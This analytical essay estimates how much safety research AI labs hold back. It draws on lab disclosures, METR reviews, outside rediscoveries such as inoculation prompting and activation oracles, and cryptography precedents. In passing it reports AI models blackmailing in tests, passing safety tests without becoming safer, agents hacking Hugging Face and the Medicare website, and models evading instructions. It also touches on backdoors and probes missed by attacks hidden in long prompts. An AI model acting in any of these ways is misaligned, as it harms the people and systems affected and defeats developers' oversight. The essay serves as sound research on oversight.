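The three companies together were probably holding between a dozen and 120 papers' worth of safety results in mid-2026 that they would later release, with about 45 as a middle estimate. The top of the range depends heavily on the assumption that lags follow an exponential curve. Under that assumption, a visible lag of 18 months implies a true average of about 30 months, because the curve includes a long tail of very late papers. If every paper took exactly 18 months, the visible and true lags would be equal, and the companies would be holding about 88 papers' worth.

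Chance also adds a little uncertainty. If results arise at random and independently, an expected stock of 45 unreleased results would usually turn out to be between about 32 and 58. The lag matters far more, since going from 3 months to 18 changes the estimate ninefold.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a safety paper. Stein-Perlman called his spreadsheet, *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, unreliable. He mostly left out collaborations with outside researchers and said his inclusion choices were somewhat inconsistent. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a much broader definition, which includes topics such as bias and privacy, and also covers Meta and Microsoft. It counts 383 corporate papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 6 a month. With a 9-month lag, that implies about 55 unreleased papers at any time, or 36 if each company gets credit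 only for its share of a paper's authors. Both figures are probably low for today, because the average includes years when the field was much smaller.

All of these estimates count papers, so they leave out practical safety work that seldom becomes one. Delaney and colleagues note this limit in their own data and expect the reasons for not publishing to vary by subject. They argue that interpretability is relatively safe to publish, but that some work on defending models against attacks is better kept private because attackers could use it to get around the defenses. If so, the topics of published papers are a poor guide to the topics of unpublished work. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and 10 were about robustness, which includes resistance to attacks.

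They found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers. For that subject, the formula gives an estimate of zero unreleased results however long the lag, because it only scales up what a lab has already begun to publish.

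## How much more do the labs know about safety than they have published?

The largest labs probably had dozens of unreleased safety papers in mid-2026, but the number doesn't show whether any of them matters. Ten small refinements to RLHF would matter less than one finding that a popular model had learned to pass a safety test without becoming safer. One way to judge how much unpublished results matter is to pick a past date, use later releases to work out which results the labs already had, and ask how much each would have changed outsiders' views.

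### What the labs were holding on January 1, 2026

By January 1, 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been on sale for about three months and had an almost perfect score on blackmail tests. Outsiders couldn't tell from its system card that Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like those tests. Knowing this would have made the score much less reassuring, though it wouldn't have been a complete surprise, because Anthropic had already disclosed that the model often suspected it was being tested.

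Anthropic had also changed its training for Claude Opus 4.5, adding the conversations about difficult advice and the documents about Claude's constitution. Knowing this would have led outsiders to trust Opus 4.5 a little more, but it would have helped developers at other companies most. A company trying to stop its own agents from blackmailing people would probably have started as Anthropic did, by training on scenarios like the test. Anthropic dropped that approach with Opus 4.5, which suggests it already had doubts.

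A simpler improvement also stayed private until May. When training its models to handle harmful requests in ordinary chats, Anthropic began adding descriptions of tools and varying the system prompts. The change substantially reduced misconduct in tests like the blackmail one, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Another developer could have acted on a two-sentence description of the change. Anthropic gives no date for the finding but lists it among the methods it has adopted since Claude 4, so it probably had the result by January.

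Google DeepMind almost certainly knew by then that a common type of probe misses attacks hidden in very long prompts, since it published the finding later that month. OpenAI had had a text watermark for more than two years. But it had confirmed in 2024 that the tool existed, and Google had published a watermark of its own, so publishing the details would have changed few minds.

| Result | Did the lab have it on January 1, 2026? | Effect on an outsider's view of a model | Effect on an outsider's view of a method |
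|---|---|---|---|
| Training Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test | Yes | Large, since their scores would count for less | Some, as a warning about training on a test |
| Difficult advice and constitution documents | Yes | Small, in favor of Opus 4.5 | Large |
| Tool descriptions in safety exercises | Probably | Small | Large |
| Failure of simple probes on long prompts | Almost certainly | Small | Large |
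| OpenAI's text watermark | Yes | None | Small |
| Sonnet 4.5's misconduct in unfamiliar situations | Unclear | Large | Small |
| Natural language autoencoder | Unclear | None yet | Large |
| An OpenAI model's upload of a file in October 2025 | Apparently not | Some | None |

The dates of two important results are too imprecise to show how long Anthropic held them before publishing. The first is that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, which customers would want to know. Anthropic published this in May in a comparison that included the Claude 4.6 models, so it finished the comparison after January 1, but it could have tested Sonnet 4.5 against Opus 4.5 as early as November. The second result comes from a related experiment that used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. The researchers may have run this experiment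 long before May, or they may have kept the old version to compare new results with earlier ones.

The natural language autoencoder is equally hard to classify. Anthropic trained it on an early version of Opus 4.6 and was using it by February, so a first version may have existed on January 1. Even if it did, Anthropic had probably not yet learned anything from it about a commercially available model.

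The uploaded file shows a limit on what labs know. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the file by January 1, so the company knew no more about it than anyone else.

This exercise covers only results that came out by late November 2026, so it misses anything the labs have kept for longer. The answer also depends on the date chosen. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare website and that others had posted thousands of messages on a German wiki. It also had several reports of models evading instructions. The public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and this information would have shown that it wasn't an isolated failure. Failures in a lab's own models can therefore make the unpublished material much more important within a few months, even if the lab's research hardly changes.

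### What reviewers with inside access found

METR has seen some of the material that Anthropic withholds from the public. In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. It also shared an internal critique by its stress-testing team, answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

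METR (2026) did similar work on a later sabotage report about Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy. It then reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material METR had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

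METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it (METR, 2026). METR relied partly on newer evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic would have had good reason to show METR any much stronger private evidence, so the company seems to have known less about this question than readers might have assumed from its confidence.

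The evidence from OpenAI is more limited. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR removed from one of its reports after OpenAI reviewed it. The cuts included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. According to Sato, none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

These reviews are good evidence that Anthropic's redactions weren't hiding an obviously dangerous model, but weak evidence about unpublished research. METR was judging particular risks and had no reason to ask for every training method the companies had developed. The companies also controlled much of what METR saw.

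### Methods that outsiders found at about the same time

If outsiders keep finding the same methods as the labs, the labs probably don't have a long lead. Inoculation prompting is the best example. Three teams described versions of it in October 2025, and Anthropic followed in November with its larger study of cheating on programming tasks.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group outside the labs, and needed no special access. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

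They then tried the technique on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented the wider misbehavior. A similar prompt also protected a model against a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers bad behavior, even though the researchers didn't tell the model the phrase.

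They tested their version of the technique only in supervised learning and didn't know whether it would work in reinforcement learning, where Anthropic needed it. After training, a prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out wider misconduct.

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues did test reinforcement learning in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, published on October 14, 2025. Their related method uses two prompts. The model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages bad behavior, such as lying. The researchers then train it on those answers as if it had been responding to a prompt that allowed lying, which gives it practice in behaving well even when it has permission not to.

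The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a flawed reward that favored lies a weak detector had missed. The method reduced lying and improved the model's score when lies earned nothing, but with a stronger detector it lowered the score compared with ordinary training. They also tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, but there they used supervised learning on the highest-scoring answers. Neither test used a company's real training tasks, whereas Anthropic's November study did.

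The teams weren't fully independent. Azarbal and Gillioz also worked on the paper by Wichers and colleagues from Anthropic's fellowship program, and that paper's two lead researchers worked on Azarbal's. Tan and colleagues were more separate, but they thanked Samuel Marks of Anthropic for feedback. Some of the similarity may come from conversation. This weakens the evidence for independent discovery, but the case still suggests that ideas like this don't stay inside one company for long.

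Tools for reading activations followed a similar path. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues published *Activation Oracles* in December 2025, along with code and trained models. Their method inserts activations from one model into the prompt of a second model, the oracle, in place of a few dummy characters. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about hidden instructions or whether a movie review is positive. It also learns to predict the words just before or after the text that produced an activation.

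One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Training the smallest oracle took about 10 hours on one high-end chip, so universities could easily build on the work.

Four of the team worked at Anthropic, which also announced the method on its alignment blog, so this wasn't an outside discovery either. But it did give outsiders a method to test. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles invented details when pushed to be specific. In many apparent successes, the oracle could have inferred the nearby text and answered from that, without reading anything deeper about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes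 these problems to parts of the original training data and reports partial improvements from better conversations and from using activations from several layers at once.

Chalnev's version has the same basic design as Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. Chalnev built it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and described it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, a post labeled an interim report.

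The descriptions contained enough information to pick out the right activation from a set of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. They were much less useful for answering questions. A language model reading the descriptions could tell whether a text was positive or negative 72.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a simple probe on the same activations. When Qwen was about to finish a multiplication with a two-digit answer, the description never gave the correct number, although a probe could read the first digit every time. Chalnev concluded that the tool's descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

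| Lab method | Outside version | When it came out | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues | October 2025 | Any test in reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation prompting | Azarbal and colleagues | October 14, 2025 | Reinforcement learning on a large model, and a company's real training tasks |
| Natural language autoencoder | Karvonen and colleagues (partly Anthropic staff) | December 2025 | A way to learn without known answers |
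| Natural language autoencoder | Chalnev | Between December 2025 and May 7, 2026 | Large models, reliable details and use in audits |

Chalnev's post must have come out between December and May, because it builds on the December paper and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite it in their May paper. Anthropic was using its own tool by February, so its lead on the basic design, counted from that first known use, was at most about three months and may have been zero.

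These cases also show that outsiders sometimes know things the labs don't. Independent researchers found the weaknesses of activation oracles because the code was public. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for the autoencoder between February and May.

Still, counting rediscoveries makes the labs' lead look shorter than it is, because outsiders can only rediscover what they are able to study. Anyone with a small open model could have invented inoculation prompting, but no university could have worked out what Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on.

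### Two secrets from cryptography

AI labs are young, so nobody yet knows how long their best-kept results will stay secret. Cryptography offers two older cases in which secret work later became public, and each allows separate estimates of the lag and the lead.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way in 1974 for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

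The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a key-exchange method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in 1997.

The other case concerns differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes. An attacker encodes many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the coded versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. IBM's researchers knew about this method by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and strengthened the cipher against it.

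Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, around 1990. They found that the US Data Encryption Standard resisted it surprisingly well, while some other ciphers were easy to break. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the standard's designers at IBM, confirmed that the company had known about the attack when it designed the standard. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack.

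| Result | Known in secret | Found in public | Revealed | Lead | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 6 years | 27 years |
| The method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 | 4 years | 24 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 1997 | 2 years | 23 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | 1994 | About 16 years or more | About 20 years or more |

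Someone who knew only the disclosure lags would have guessed that IBM and GCHQ were both more than 20 years ahead. That would have been roughly right for IBM but badly wrong for GCHQ, which was 2 to 6 years ahead.

The IBM case also shows that a public product can contain a secret. Anyone could read the full cipher, but its designers wouldn't explain parts of it. Those parts were a defense against the attack, though some critics suspected they hid a weakness. Other designers who didn't know about the attack kept producing ciphers that it could break. Something similar could happen if a lab kept quiet about a weakness in a common safety method after fixing it in its own models.

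Two differences suggest that AI labs should have shorter leads over public research than GCHQ or IBM did. British law stopped GCHQ's staff from discussing their work, whereas AI researchers change employers and often write papers with outsiders. And hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies worked on cryptography in 1970, while many universities and independent groups now study AI safety.

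Cryptographers, however, could study the American standard in full and test any idea about it on their own computers. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can examine Claude or GPT-6 Astra in that way. Outsiders have to work with smaller open models, where some results may not appear.

Time also matters more in AI. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a lead of three or four months can last a whole generation of models. A lead that short could determine which safety methods go into the models people use.

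Finally, these two cases can't show how long the longest leads last. People remember them because they are striking, and both secrets came out after outsiders had found the same thing. If an agency made a discovery in 1974 that nobody has repeated, it may still be secret.

### How far ahead are the labs?

Some people will conclude that the labs are well ahead of outside researchers. The labs have models that outsiders can't use yet, records of how they trained them, and far more computing power than a university. One company kept differential cryptanalysis, an important result, to itself for 16 years, and OpenAI reportedly had a text watermark ready about 14 months before Google published one. OpenAI and Anthropic could also have results that nobody outside has thought to look for.

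The strongest evidence against a large lead in safety methods is how the labs' own models have behaved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it. A company with a powerful unpublished way of controlling its agents would presumably have used it. This isn't conclusive, because a lab may decide a method is too expensive or unpopular to use. The watermark, for example, went unused for about three years. But a watermark mainly helps other people, whereas OpenAI had a strong interest in controlling its own agents.

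A more plausible view is that the labs' lead is short for general methods and long for facts about their own models. Outsiders had the idea of training models on instructions within nine months of OpenAI's first use of it, and had versions of inoculation prompting and the autoencoder at about the same time as Anthropic. But they learned what Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on only because Anthropic told them, and Anthropic could have kept it secret for as long as it liked. METR's reviews fit this view, since METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the facts but could judge them with its own tests.

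Others think most of what the labs keep to themselves is practical know-how. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most unpublished safety research probably has an ordinary explanation, such as the time it takes to write a paper or results that add little to earlier work. Anthropic also credits some of its progress to "more prosaic improvements" to its training data, exercises and rewards, which it doesn't describe in detail.

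Know-how can decide whether a method works. Without the final rewriting step, Anthropic's training on difficult advice barely reduced misconduct. Another company could have heard about the idea, tried it without the rewriting, and concluded that it didn't work.

This know-how also includes failed attempts. Anthropic tried using its existing RLHF reward model to choose good answers for its training scenarios. This worked even worse than simply keeping the examples of good conduct, probably because the reward model was bad at judging such situations. Most developers who use RLHF have a reward model and could easily try the same thing.

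These two views are compatible, and together they explain the documented cases better than a large secret lead would. The labs are probably less than a year ahead on general ideas, and sometimes not ahead at all. They know much more about how to make those ideas work on a large model, and more still about the models they sell. This judgement is weakest for research that only a lab can do, such as experiments on its most capable unreleased models. If a lab had found something important there, outsiders would have had little chance of finding it independently, and neither the rediscoveries nor the look-back to January would reveal it.
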